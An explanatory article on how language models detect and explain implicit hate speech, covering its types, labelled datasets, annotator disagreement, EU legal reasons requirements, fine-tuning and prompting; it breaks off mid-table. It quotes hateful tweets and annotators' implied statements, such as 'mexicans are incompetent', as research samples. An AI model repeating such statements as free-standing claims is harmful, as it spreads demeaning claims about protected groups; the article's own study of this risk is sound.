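# Detecting and explaining implicit hate speech with language models, and the risk that explanations repeat it

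## What implicit hate speech is and who needs it explained

The United Nations, in *Understanding hate speech*, defines hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" against a person or group because of who they are, including their race, religion, gender, disability, health status or sexual orientation. The definition excludes remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith. It has no legal force, and international human rights law has no agreed definition of hate speech. That law prohibits something narrower, incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) adopts the UN wording for a system that detects and explains hate speech, and notes that legal definitions often stop at explicit incitement to violence. So a post can be hateful by the UN's standard,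 and break a social media platform's rules, without breaking any law.

Implicit hate speech disparages people for a protected characteristic indirectly, without slurs or open attack. For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected thousands of examples from the Twitter accounts of American hate groups and their followers. One tweet they gave annotators as an example of explicit hate speech names "all brown people" and adds "hate them all", which needs no explanation. A post they class as implicit reads, "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." It contains no slur or insult and does not mention its target group, the people it demeans.

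Some definitions of hate speech don't cover implicit forms. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) builds definitions from separate components, and researchers can include or omit the sentence about irony, stereotypes and coded language.

### From the words to the hidden claim

Taken literally, the post about good places to live says that two facts go together and that this is not due to chance. It gives no cause, so the reader has to supply one. Because the post is on a hate group's account, the cause that comes to mind is the old racist belief that white people build good places and other people spoil them. Combined with that belief, the post makes the hidden claim that white people are superior. The entry on implicature in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general phenomenon as meaning one thing by saying something else. A short sentence that spells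 out the hidden claim is called the implied statement.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, explains why a speaker can deny an unstated message. A hearer must rely on unstated assumptions to recover it. If different assumptions would give the same sentence another sensible meaning, the speaker can claim to have meant that and protest that they were "just saying". The writer of the post could claim to have meant that white-majority countries grew rich at the expense of others. That is a respectable argument, and a historian might open a lecture with the same sentence. Someone who wrote sarcastically can disown the literal words as well.

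Denying the hidden message does not always work. Camp argues that when every reasonable reading commits the speaker to that message, others can hold the speaker to it, whatever the speaker claims to have intended. The test is how a reasonable hearer would understand the words in context. That seems the right test for a moderator too, but it requires knowing the context, and a moderator or a model often has only the post.

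Some implicit hate speech uses dogwhistles, coded expressions that only part of the audience understands. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 of them in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*. When a politician attacks the "cosmopolitan" elite, many listeners hear "worldly" and a few hear "Jewish". In Camp's typical cases, everyone in the conversation understands the message and some pretend not to, whereas much of a dogwhistle's audience does not know there is a hidden message.

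Exposing a dogwhistle's hidden meaning can stop it from working. During the 1988 presidential campaign, a group that supported George Bush ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder who had committed rape while on leave from prison. His name became a coded appeal to white fear. Critics soon explicitly called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that use of the name in Congress then shifted quickly from very conservative speakers to more liberal ones, and it stopped working as a dogwhistle. One case is weak evidence, but it is the best argument for explaining hidden meanings openly.

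Coded language is not hateful in itself. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a study of its use on TikTok and Bluesky, points out that vulnerable users also write in code to protect themselves.

### Six types

ElSherief and colleagues divide implicit hate speech into six types. White grievance casts the majority as the real victims of racism, as in a tweet that calls it racist that Black lives matter and white lives apparently don't. Incitement to violence also includes boasts of the in-group's unity and praise for hate groups and their ideologies, such as a tweet that identifies Hitler with Germany and promises that Germans will rise again. Inferiority language ranks one group below another. It includes the post about the best places to live and comparisons of people to animals or disease.

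Irony covers sarcasm, humour and satire at a protected group's expense. One example is a tweet expressing mock horror that Disney will have to hire Americans. From a trade union, this might be a complaint about labour policy, but in the context of a hate group it insinuates that the company hires only non-whites. Stereotypes and misinformation associate a group with crime, terrorism or the like. Examples include Holocaust denial and a tweet asking whether someone can tell Black people in Chicago to stop killing each other. The last type, threats and intimidation, covers threats to people's rights and opportunities, such as a demand to end all non-white immigration. It excludes open threats of violence, which count as explicit hate speech.

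Grievance, incitement and stereotypes made up 88% of the 4,153 implicit posts, and threats about 1%, before the researchers added extra examples of the rarer types. Only 58 posts fitted none of the six types, so the types cover this sample well. But the posts came from American hate groups between 2015 and 2017, and posts from other countries or later years may differ.

The scheme also mixes content and form. Five of the types describe what a post conveys, while irony describes how, so a sarcastic post about inferiority fits two types. ElSherief and colleagues accept such overlaps. *Cracking the Code* (2025) sorts by form alone, into irony, metaphor, pun, argot, abbreviation and idiom, and found all six in both Chinese and English posts. Content matters more to someone who wants to know why a post is hateful, because knowing that it contains a pun doesn't tell them what the pun is about.

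### Language models and their scores

A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of language by predicting words in very large amounts of general text. This first stage of training is called pretraining. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of one task, such as posts that people have labelled as hateful or not. They can also skip the further training and describe the task in a prompt, the written input the model responds to. Either way, they get a detector, a system that labels posts.

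How well a model explains a dogwhistle can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for the covert meanings of the dogwhistles in their study. It gave the right meaning in 8.5% of its answers with a bare prompt, and in 54.3% when the prompt defined a dogwhistle and mentioned that the term "secretly" meant something. GPT-3 is now outdated, but the experiment shows that a model may know things that a plain question doesn't bring out.

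Researchers usually score a detector on precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful posts that the detector flags. ElSherief and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to separate implicit hate speech from harmless posts. Its precision was 72.1%, so about 28 of every 100 posts it flagged were harmless (false positives). Its recall was 66.0%, so it missed 34 of every 100 hateful posts.

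F1 combines the two scores in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BERT's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, is 68.9%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a detector that flags everything scores poorly when few posts are hateful. Suppose that 10 posts in 100 are hateful and a detector flags all 100. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 10%. The ordinary average of the two is 55%, but the F1 is about 18%.

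A reader can't learn from these numbers why a particular post got its label. The simplest way to explain a label is to highlight the words that most affected the detector's output, which methods such as LIME and SHAP find by altering the post and measuring how the output changes. Huang, Kwak and An (2022), in *Chain of Explanation*, consider this reliable for explicit hate speech. If the highlighted word is a slur, the reader knows what it means and needs no further explanation.

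Implicit hate speech needs an explanation in sentences, because highlighting words doesn't show what a post insinuates. If "majority white" is highlighted in the post about good places to live, the reader learns which words influenced the detector but not what the insult is, because it has to be inferred. Highlighting works little better for dogwhistles. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", which can mean the food, but which some people use to call a person liberal and therefore weak and effeminate. Highlighting the word doesn't show which sense the writer had in mind, or explain the coded sense to a reader who has never seen it.

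### Who reads the explanation

The first person to read an explanation is the moderator who decides what happens to the post. ElSherief and colleagues expect explanations to help moderators judge the severity and type of a flagged message. Platforms often outsource this work, and *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes moderators outside the Global North who look at distressing material all day for as little as $1.80 an hour. These moderators may never have heard of an American dogwhistle and need to be told plainly what it means. They also need to be able to recognize a wrong explanation, since the detector may have flagged a historian's post by mistake.

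The poster has different needs. ElSherief and colleagues suggest showing people the implied meaning of a post before they publish it, much as Instagram warns users about offensive comments, so that they can reconsider. Other posters see the explanation only after a platform has removed their post, and some will appeal. Liartis and colleagues observe that users who get no reasons cannot understand or contest a decision. These posters will read the explanation as an accusation, so it has to be specific enough to answer. Those who meant no harm will also want to know where the hateful reading came from.

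The public also needs explanations, including members of the target group. An explanation may teach a bystander that a familiar word has a second meaning, while members of the target group may already know that meaning and want to see that the platform has understood it. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services and found that all of them let too much implicit hate speech through, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The services also wrongly flagged replies that challenge hate speech and slurs that a group has reclaimed. A platform can therefore leave an insult up and remove the target's reply to it, and that person needs both decisions explained.

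### The legal duty to give reasons

In the European Union the poster's claim to an explanation has the force of law. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, obliges a hosting service to give an affected user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes a post, suspends payments, or suspends or closes an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement must contain at least:

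- what the service has done and, where relevant, in which territory and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances on which it relied, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a report;
- any use of automated means to find the post or to take the decision;
- the law or the contractual term that it applied, and why it thinks the post falls under it;
- how the user can seek redress, for instance through an internal complaint, an out-of-court settlement or the courts.

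The duty does not apply if the service has no contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material, or if the service acted on an official order under Article 9. Article 16 gives a person who reported the post as illegal a narrower right, to be told the decision and how to challenge it. Article 20 bars online platforms, except small ones, from deciding complaints solely by automated means.

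Article 17 requires the information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", though it doesn't mention implied meaning. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement of reasons as a tool for understanding and potentially challenging a decision. If a notice cites only the rule against hate speech, whoever wrote the post about good places to live will either not understand the decision or be able to pretend not to. The service must also give the facts it relied on. A notice seems unlikely to meet this requirement if a model wrote a plausible reason afterwards that played no part in the decision.

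A precise explanation of implicit hate speech can be more openly hateful than the original post. In one sarcastic tweet from the Latent Hatred collection, the writer marvels that Black people seem to thrive only "in white countries", and an annotator wrote out the implied statement as "black people can't survive without white people". The annotator interpreted the tweet correctly, but the sentence is more bluntly racist than the tweet and, by itself, reads like somebody's opinion. Huang and colleagues warn that the explanations their models generate may contain hateful expressions and distress readers. Camp describes the same problem in conversation, where a hearer who spells out an insinuation invites the reply "You said it, not me". If readers notice them, quotation marks or a phrase such as "the post implies" can signal that the writer is only reporting the claim.

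To explain an implicitly hateful post, a person or a model must state the claim the post left unsaid. That statement can itself be hateful, and it may reach people who missed the claim in the original.

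## Labelling posts with their hidden meaning

People have to spell out what posts imply before a model can learn to do it. Researchers pay annotators to label posts, use most of the labelled posts to train a model, and hold back the rest to test it. The Latent Hatred dataset is the best example to follow because ElSherief and colleagues describe every step of making it and researchers still use it. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026), for example, trains and tests detectors on it.

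### From 4.7 million tweets to 6,346

ElSherief and colleagues began with a list of American hate groups kept by the Southern Poverty Law Center. They took the eight largest ideological clusters, including white nationalists, Black separatists and anti-Muslim groups, and chose the three accounts with the most followers in each. These accounts posted 4,748,226 tweets, retweets and replies from 2015 to 2017.

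The researchers then identified the 25 words most typical of each ideology, such as "sharia" or "border", and kept only tweets that contained one of them. To remove explicit hate speech, they dropped every tweet that an older detector, HateSonar, classed as offensive, and every tweet with a word from two lists of slurs and swear words. As a result, only 3.2% of the hateful tweets in the finished dataset contain an expletive.

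Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then read a definition of hate speech based on Twitter's rules, with examples, and had to pass a five-question test. Three workers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate, and each tweet received the majority label. This produced 19,112 labelled tweets, of which 933 were explicit, 4,909 implicit and 13,291 not hateful (the three counts add up to 21 more than the stated total).

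The harmless tweets in Latent Hatred come from the same accounts as the hateful ones. A detector trained on them therefore learns to tell a hate group's hateful tweets from its harmless ones, but its training data includes few tweets by historians or trade unionists, whose posts a platform also has to handle.

Sorting the implicit tweets into the six types was too hard for the crowd workers, whose agreement stayed below 30% in trials. The researchers instead hired three research assistants and trained them on seven small batches. The budget allowed for only one assistant per tweet, so each then labelled a separate share. The assistants also threw out tweets they considered harmless, about 15% of those the crowd had called implicit hate, which left 4,153.

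Some types were now very rare, with only 57 threats and 134 ironic tweets. To find more, the researchers trained BERT on the labels they had, ran it over 364,300 unlabelled tweets, and sampled 1,800 of its predictions for each of the three rarest types. They added posts from two other datasets, and the experts labelled all the new posts. The total rose to 6,346, with 666 threats and 797 ironic posts. ElSherief and colleagues note that posts BERT can find may be easier to classify than average, and that posts from other datasets have quirks a model can exploit. More than nine in ten of the threats were added in this way, so a good score on threats may overstate how well a model detects them.

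In the last step, two annotators wrote down the target group and the implied statement for each of the 6,346 posts.

### What the agreement figures mean

All three crowd workers gave the same label to 45.6% of the tweets, and at least two of them agreed on 95.3%, so about half the tweets have a label decided by a two-to-one vote. Three people choosing at random among three labels would produce a majority 78% of the time, which makes the 95.3% weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

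Kappa is a measure that allows for luck. It gives the agreement between annotators beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label 90% of posts harmless. They would agree on 82% of posts by chance. If they agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

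The three experts reached a kappa of 0.61 on 150 tweets after their training, and 0.55 on another 150 halfway through the labelling. That is moderate agreement, but it varied widely between types. At the halfway check, kappa was 0.66 for threats and 0.63 for white grievance, but only 0.31 for irony, probably in large part because irony overlaps with the other types. Only one expert labelled each tweet, so a colleague with the same training might well have given many of the ironic ones a different label.

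### The format of an implied statement

Annotators wrote the implied statements in a set format. They first identified the group the post referred to, then stated what the post implied about that group. The statement had to begin with the group, followed by a verb such as "are", "do" or "commit" and the rest of the predicate. Sample openings included "GROUP are" and "GROUP kill". For a tweet telling Mexicans that they come to a white-majority country because they couldn't build one, the annotator wrote "mexicans are incompetent".

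In *Social Bias Frames* (2019), Sap, Gabriel and colleagues designed the pattern for stereotypes. Their standard example is the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which implies that women are less qualified. The pattern works well for remarks like this because it names the group and the accusation in a few words, so researchers can easily compare two sentences that follow it.

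Labelling a post with its hidden meaning works less well for a threat or a call to action. One tweet classed as incitement reads "white revolution is the only solution". The annotator entered "white people" as the target group and "white people are superior to other races" as the hidden meaning. This captures the belief behind the tweet but omits the call for a revolution. The annotator also named the group the writer favours, an easy mistake when the form's question is which group a post refers to instead of which group it demeans.

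A more serious flaw is that the pattern has no place to say whose claim it is. On the form, the question above the box made it clear that the annotator was reporting what a tweet implied, but the dataset contains only the answer. A model that learns to reproduce answers like "Mexicans are incompetent" therefore learns to write hateful assertions without attributing them to anyone. Anyone who uses the data could fix this by putting "the post implies that" before every statement.

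### Three other datasets

Much of the other research relies on three datasets. Sap and colleagues built the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) for their format. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write the posts in *ToxiGen*. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to highlight words in the *HateXplain* posts. The table compares the three with Latent Hatred. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

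| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | Twitter accounts of American hate groups | 19,112 tweets, then 6,346 implicit posts with implied statements | Explicit, implicit or not hateful; type; target group; implied statement | All three agree on 45.6%; kappa for types 0.61, later 0.55 |
| SBIC | Reddit, Twitter and hate sites | 44,671 posts | Offensiveness, intent, sexual content, target group, implied statement, whether the writer may belong to the group | Alpha 0.45 on average, 0.51 for offensiveness |
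| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 274,186 statements about 13 groups | Toxic or benign, according to the prompt | Kappa 0.46 on a sample of 792 |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab, a site popular with white supremacists | 20,148 posts | Hateful, offensive or normal; target group; highlighted words | Alpha 0.46 |

Many of SBIC's posts are jokes. Almost 14,000 came from three Reddit forums for offensive humour, and ElSherief and colleagues note that 31% of posts are questions that lead up to a mean joke. A model can learn to recognise this format without understanding the joke. It can also learn to react to the name of a group, since over 93% of the posts that mention Jewish people are toxic, a figure that Hartvigsen and colleagues take from earlier work. SBIC's annotators judged whether a post could offend anyone, so a crude insult to one person counts as offensive. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit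 Hate Speech Generalizability* labels all of SBIC's offensive posts "hate", so some of the hate detection it reports is really detection of rudeness.

ToxiGen is meant to fix the problem with group names by including about as many benign statements as toxic ones for each group. Hartvigsen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with sentences about one group, either all toxic or all benign, and it generated another of the same kind. For 14,174 of the statements, they also used ALICE, a method that steers GPT-3's word choice towards text that a detector will misclassify. Each statement's label records only whether its prompt was toxic or benign.

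That label is often wrong. When people rated 250 statements, they confirmed 95.2% of the benign labels on ordinary statements but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. On statements made with ALICE, they confirmed 40.3% of the toxic labels. These percentages are rough because they rest on 62 toxic prompts, but a label that people reject about a third of the time is a poor guide to what is hateful. It is more sensible to test only on the 8,960 statements that people have labelled, as *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) does.

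A model can learn little about implicit hate speech from HateXplain. Mathew and colleagues used lists of offensive words to find the posts, and the three most common content words in the highlighted passages, two of them slurs, occur in 30% of the hateful posts. The dataset doesn't include statements of what the posts imply. Also, 88% of the hateful posts come from Gab and 74% of the normal ones come from Twitter, so a model might score well by telling the two sites apart. The three annotators each chose a different label for 919 posts, which the researchers left out of their analysis.

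*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) checks HateXplain's labels. A model's predictions differed from the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers who reviewed those cases judged 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. If the reviewers are right, 17% of the test labels are doubtful, and the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the posts where the prediction matched the label.

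The reported size of the Latent Hatred dataset varies between papers and even within one. The original paper gives 22,584 tweets in one place and 19,112 in another. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses 21,480, and *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* uses 18,666. Two scores reported on Latent Hatred may therefore come from different sets of posts.

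### Newer datasets and other languages

All four datasets are in English, as is most work in the field. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey, lists dozens of English hate speech datasets but only three each for Spanish, French, Indonesian and Korean. The gap matters more for implicit hate speech than for slurs, because translating a sentence can lose the belief that makes it hateful.

The most relevant new dataset is in Persian. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 10,000 tweets, 1,000 for each year from 2013 to 2022. They drew half of each year's tweets at random and half from across the full range of a detector's scores, to include borderline posts without selecting tweets by keyword. Three native speakers labelled every tweet and marked whether any hate was implicit and, if so, how it was expressed.

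Bokaei and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. Kappa was lowest, at 0.43, for tweets that relied on a cultural or historical reference, which made up 48% of the implicit ones. Annotators disagreed on these mostly because some recognised the allusion and others didn't. A majority vote can then produce the wrong label, if two annotators who missed the reference outvote the one who caught it. The team settled about 16% of the implicit tweets by discussion, compared with 6% of the explicit ones.

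*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) adds labels for implicit hate and stereotypes to 496 hateful posts in English, Spanish and Italian, each paired with a reply that counters it. The Spanish and Italian texts are human translations of the English, but the agreement score for implicit hate was 0.683 in English, 0.615 in Spanish and 0.900 in Italian. Because the material is nearly the same in each language, much of the difference must come from the annotators or the translation.

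STATE ToxiCN, a Chinese dataset from 2025, avoids free-standing hateful sentences by storing each claim with a label for whether it is hateful. According to *AEGIS* (2026), which uses the dataset, the 8,029 posts come with 9,533 records, each giving the target, what the post says about it, whether that is hateful, and the group concerned. A lexicon explains 830 slang terms. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes MFTCXplain, a smaller set of 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, which experts labelled for hate speech and the moral values at stake.

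### Whose judgement the label records

A label that depends on recognising an insinuation also depends on who is reading. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five were anti-Black without using a slur, such as a question about when white history month is. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these five posts, with a correlation of −0.57 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The correlation for conservative politics was −0.44. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. Ratings were therefore more closely related to participants' beliefs than to their race. A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, again linked racist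 beliefs to milder ratings.

Those participants gave their own opinions, but written rules don't seem to remove the effect entirely. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 people label 30 SBIC posts under a set of moderation rules, and the more liberal participants matched the researchers' labels more often. Liberals may notice more, or the researchers' own views may have shaped the labels. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

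One remedy is to ask the people whom the posts are about. SBIC could have done more of this, since its annotators were 82% White and 4% Black. But members of a target group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about posts with slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement (alpha) was between 0.06 and 0.21, barely above chance. Only 21 people completed the task, and reclaimed slurs are a special case because so much depends on who the writer is. Still, one annotator from a group probably can't speak for all of it.

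Using a model to label posts doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), ChatGPT marked 188 comments as targeting someone, while experts marked 134 on average and crowd workers 141. But it marked only one comment as targeting disability, while the experts marked about 21. Models have improved since, but their labels still reflect a judgement about what counts, and a researcher can't ask a model about its politics the way they can ask an annotator.

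### One policy or many opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that researchers should decide in advance what their labels are for. Under the prescriptive approach, annotators apply one written policy and set their own views aside. Under the descriptive approach, they give their own views, and the dataset records where they disagree.

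To show the difference, the researchers gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. The group asked whether they personally found each tweet hateful reached a kappa of 0.20, while the group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78. The third group was given only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, no better than the group giving personal opinions. A definition alone appears to leave people to follow their own instincts.

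The task may have been an easy one for guidelines, though, because the tweets came from a collection built by searching for hateful terms. It is easier to write a rule about a slur than about an insinuation, since no guideline can list every belief that a reader might have to supply. In ParsHate, three native speakers had detailed guidelines and a trial round, and still reached an agreement of only 0.51 on implicit hate. The languages and annotators differ, so the comparison is loose. But *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of unstated premises in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration, offers similar evidence. Its annotators disagreed more, and more genuinely, when they had to reconstruct the meaning from scratch than when an outside source could settle it.

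Still, a written policy is useful because a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and if it removes one in the European Union, it must tell the user which rule the post broke. People can also criticise a written policy in a way they can't criticise a crowd's instincts. But whoever writes the policy may leave out the views of the people it is meant to protect. The descriptive approach can include those views, but it needs many more annotators than most datasets have. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on one post takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, while most datasets have about three per post.

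For moderation, a policy label seems the better choice, provided the dataset also keeps each annotator's vote and version of the implied statement. A moderator would want to know if two annotators read a tweet as a joke and the third recognised a reference to a lynching.

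## Training or prompting a model to detect implicit hate

Once people have labelled enough posts, researchers can fine-tune a model on them. ElSherief and colleagues trained several classifiers to separate implicit hate speech from harmless tweets. They used 60% of their tweets for training, 20% to choose the settings and the other 20% for testing.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

For comparison, the researchers first ran two existing tools without further training. Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, reached an F1 of 55.2%, and HateSonar reached 43.8%. Both had been trained on explicit hate speech. HateSonar was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had already used it to remove offensive tweets from the collection.

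A support vector machine, an old and simple type of classifier, did better when trained on the tweets, at 64.4%. It used only the words and short phrases in each tweet. It can't infer what a tweet insinuates, so much of its score must come from vocabulary, such as words for the topics that hate groups bring up when they are being hateful.

BERT, which takes the whole sentence into account, raised F1 to 68.9%. The best version reached 70.4% with extra training tweets, which the researchers made by machine-translating existing tweets into Russian and back to produce paraphrases. Recall rose from 66.0% to 73.2%, but precision fell from 72.1% to 67.8%, and ElSherief and colleagues don't consider the overall gain significant.

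They also tried to supply the background knowledge that a human reader would have. They searched each tweet for words and phrases that appear in Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things, or in ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts. Each entry has a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. They averaged the vectors of the matching entries and attached the result to BERT's vector for the tweet. F1 dropped slightly, to 69.9% with Wikidata and 69.3% with ConceptNet. On the harder task of naming the type of implicit hate, F1 fell by about four points.

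Poor coverage may explain part of this, since only about half the tweets matched a Wikidata entry. But nearly all matched something in ConceptNet, which didn't help either. ElSherief and colleagues suggest that a detector has to reason about how the entities in a tweet relate to each other, which seems right. For the post about the best places to live, looking up "white" and "places" yields facts about each, but the insult depends on a racist belief that connects them.

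Later papers report higher scores for the same model, mostly because they use macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones. Harmless posts are more common in Latent Hatred and easier to classify correctly, so they raise the average. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* reports a macro F1 of 77.7% for ordinary fine-tuned BERT on a somewhat different selection of the tweets. Because the measure and the selection differ, the nine-point increase over the 2021 score does not measure progress.

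### Contrastive learning

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability. Researchers call this penalty cross-entropy. Contrastive learning adds a second penalty, which applies to the vectors that the model computes for whole posts. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity near 0. For a post *i*, the anchor, the supervised contrastive loss is:

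loss(i) = − (1 / |P(i)|) × Σ over p in P(i) of log [ exp(sim(i, p) / τ) / Σ over a ≠ i of exp(sim(i, a) / τ) ]

A batch is the small group of posts the model processes at once. P(i) is the set of other posts in the batch with the anchor's label, and |P(i)| is their number. The index *a* runs through every post in the batch except the anchor. The temperature τ is a small number, such as 0.1, that magnifies differences in similarity.

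The fraction compares the anchor's similarity to one post with the same label against its similarity to everything else in the batch. Training lowers the loss by making the fraction larger, which moves posts with the same label closer together and posts with different labels further apart.

With implicit hate speech, this loss can pull together posts that share only the label. The joke about Disney's hiring and a tweet that links Muslims to terrorism are both hateful, but a model gains little from treating them as similar. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, adding the loss left BERT's macro F1 on Latent Hatred at 77.7%.

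Choosing better negatives, the posts to push away, helps more. Suppose the anchor is a hateful tweet about immigrants, with a similarity of 0.8 to its one positive, the post it should resemble. With τ at 0.1, the loss is about 0.001 if the negative is a harmless tweet about football with a similarity of 0.1 to the anchor, but about 0.31 if it is a harmless tweet about immigrants with a similarity of 0.7. The model therefore learns hundreds of times more from the second tweet. Researchers call such a tweet a hard negative, and a random batch may not contain one.

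Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, look for hard negatives outside the batch. Their method, LAHN, stores the vectors of 512 to 2,048 recent posts. For each anchor, it keeps only those with the opposite label and ranks them by their similarity to the anchor multiplied by the probability that the model would wrongly give them the anchor's label. The top 16 to 64 become the negatives. The positive is the anchor itself, processed a second time with some of the model's connections randomly switched off, so LAHN doesn't pull different hateful posts together.

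With BERT, LAHN raised macro F1 on Latent Hatred from 77.5% to 78.4%. The gains were larger when the researchers tested the same detector on other datasets, from 57.1% to 62.8% on SBIC and from 60.8% to 63.2% on ToxiGen. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. Storing more posts without selecting the hard ones gave no improvement, so the gain comes from selecting them.

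*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* makes use of the implied statements that annotators wrote. Its method, ImpSH, pulls each hateful post towards its implied statement. A harmless post has none, so the method pulls it towards a copy of itself with some words replaced by synonyms. It then pushes the post away from one negative, with this loss:

loss = max(0, distance to positive − distance to negative + α)

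The loss is zero once the negative is at least the margin α further away than the positive. ImpSH chooses the negative from posts with the opposite label, taking the nearest one that is further away than the positive but still within the margin. This excludes posts that are already easy to tell apart and posts even closer than the positive, which might be mislabeled.

The table gives the paper's macro F1 scores for BERT after training on Latent Hatred. People built the DynaHate dataset with a detector in the loop to collect posts that are hard for detectors.

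| Training method | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 77.7 | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| With supervised contrastive loss | 77.7 | 59.8 | 52.2 |
| ImpCon: posts pulled towards implied statements, ordinary negatives | 78.0 | 60.8 | 57.9 |
| SharedCon: posts pulled towards similar posts with the same label | 78.4 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| AugSH: ImpSH with synonym copies in place of implied statements | 77.8 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
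| ImpSH | 78.3 | 61.4 | 59.2 |

On Latent Hatred itself, the choice of method hardly affects the score. On the other two datasets, a better method adds up to eight points, but the scores start very low. Both datasets are about half hateful, so random guessing would score about 50%, and ordinary BERT does only slightly better than that on DynaHate. Part of the drop on SBIC comes from its broader labels, which also cover rudeness to individuals. Even with these gains, a platform shouldn't expect a detector trained on one community's posts to work on another's.

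The comparison of ImpSH with AugSH suggests that implied statements are worth collecting, since replacing them with synonym copies loses most of the gain. However, when Kim and colleagues trained LAHN on SBIC, it scored slightly worse on average with implied statements than without, and they suspect that the statements are of poor quality. SharedCon uses no implied statements, and with BERT it beats ImpSH on SBIC and is only 0.1 points behind on DynaHate. With HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive Reddit comments, ImpSH is ahead on both datasets, by 1.5 and 3.1 points. A platform that only needs a detector might still skip collecting implied statements, since their advantage is small and depends on the model.

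### Prompting

A zero-shot prompt describes the task and includes the post, and a few-shot prompt adds labelled examples. A prompt can also include instructions to reason step by step before answering, or to name the target group.

Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*, tested different prompts on 2,147 posts from Latent Hatred. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, and Google's smaller Flan-T5 to choose one of three labels: explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. With a plain prompt, the macro F1 scores were 32%, 36% and 63% respectively. Adding definitions of the labels raised them to 36%, 42% and 66%. Asking for the target group as well as the label gave 35%, 47% and 63%. Combining definitions with other additions rarely helped further.

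Roy and colleagues recommend putting the target group in the prompt, and report average gains of 20–30% across their datasets. On Latent Hatred, only GPT-3.5 improved, from 52% to 61%, while text-davinci-003 stayed at 68% and Flan-T5 fell from 63% to 57%. Even GPT-3.5's gain is doubtful because the prompt contained a strong hint about the answer. Annotators had recorded targets only for hateful posts, so the researchers gave "none" as the target of every harmless post. Asking the model to name the group itself is a fairer test, but its benefits were uneven.

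Examples in the prompt can make a much larger difference. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 posts from Latent Hatred, half of them hateful, first with no examples and then with one hateful and one harmless example:

| Model | F1 without examples | F1 with two examples |
|---|---|---|
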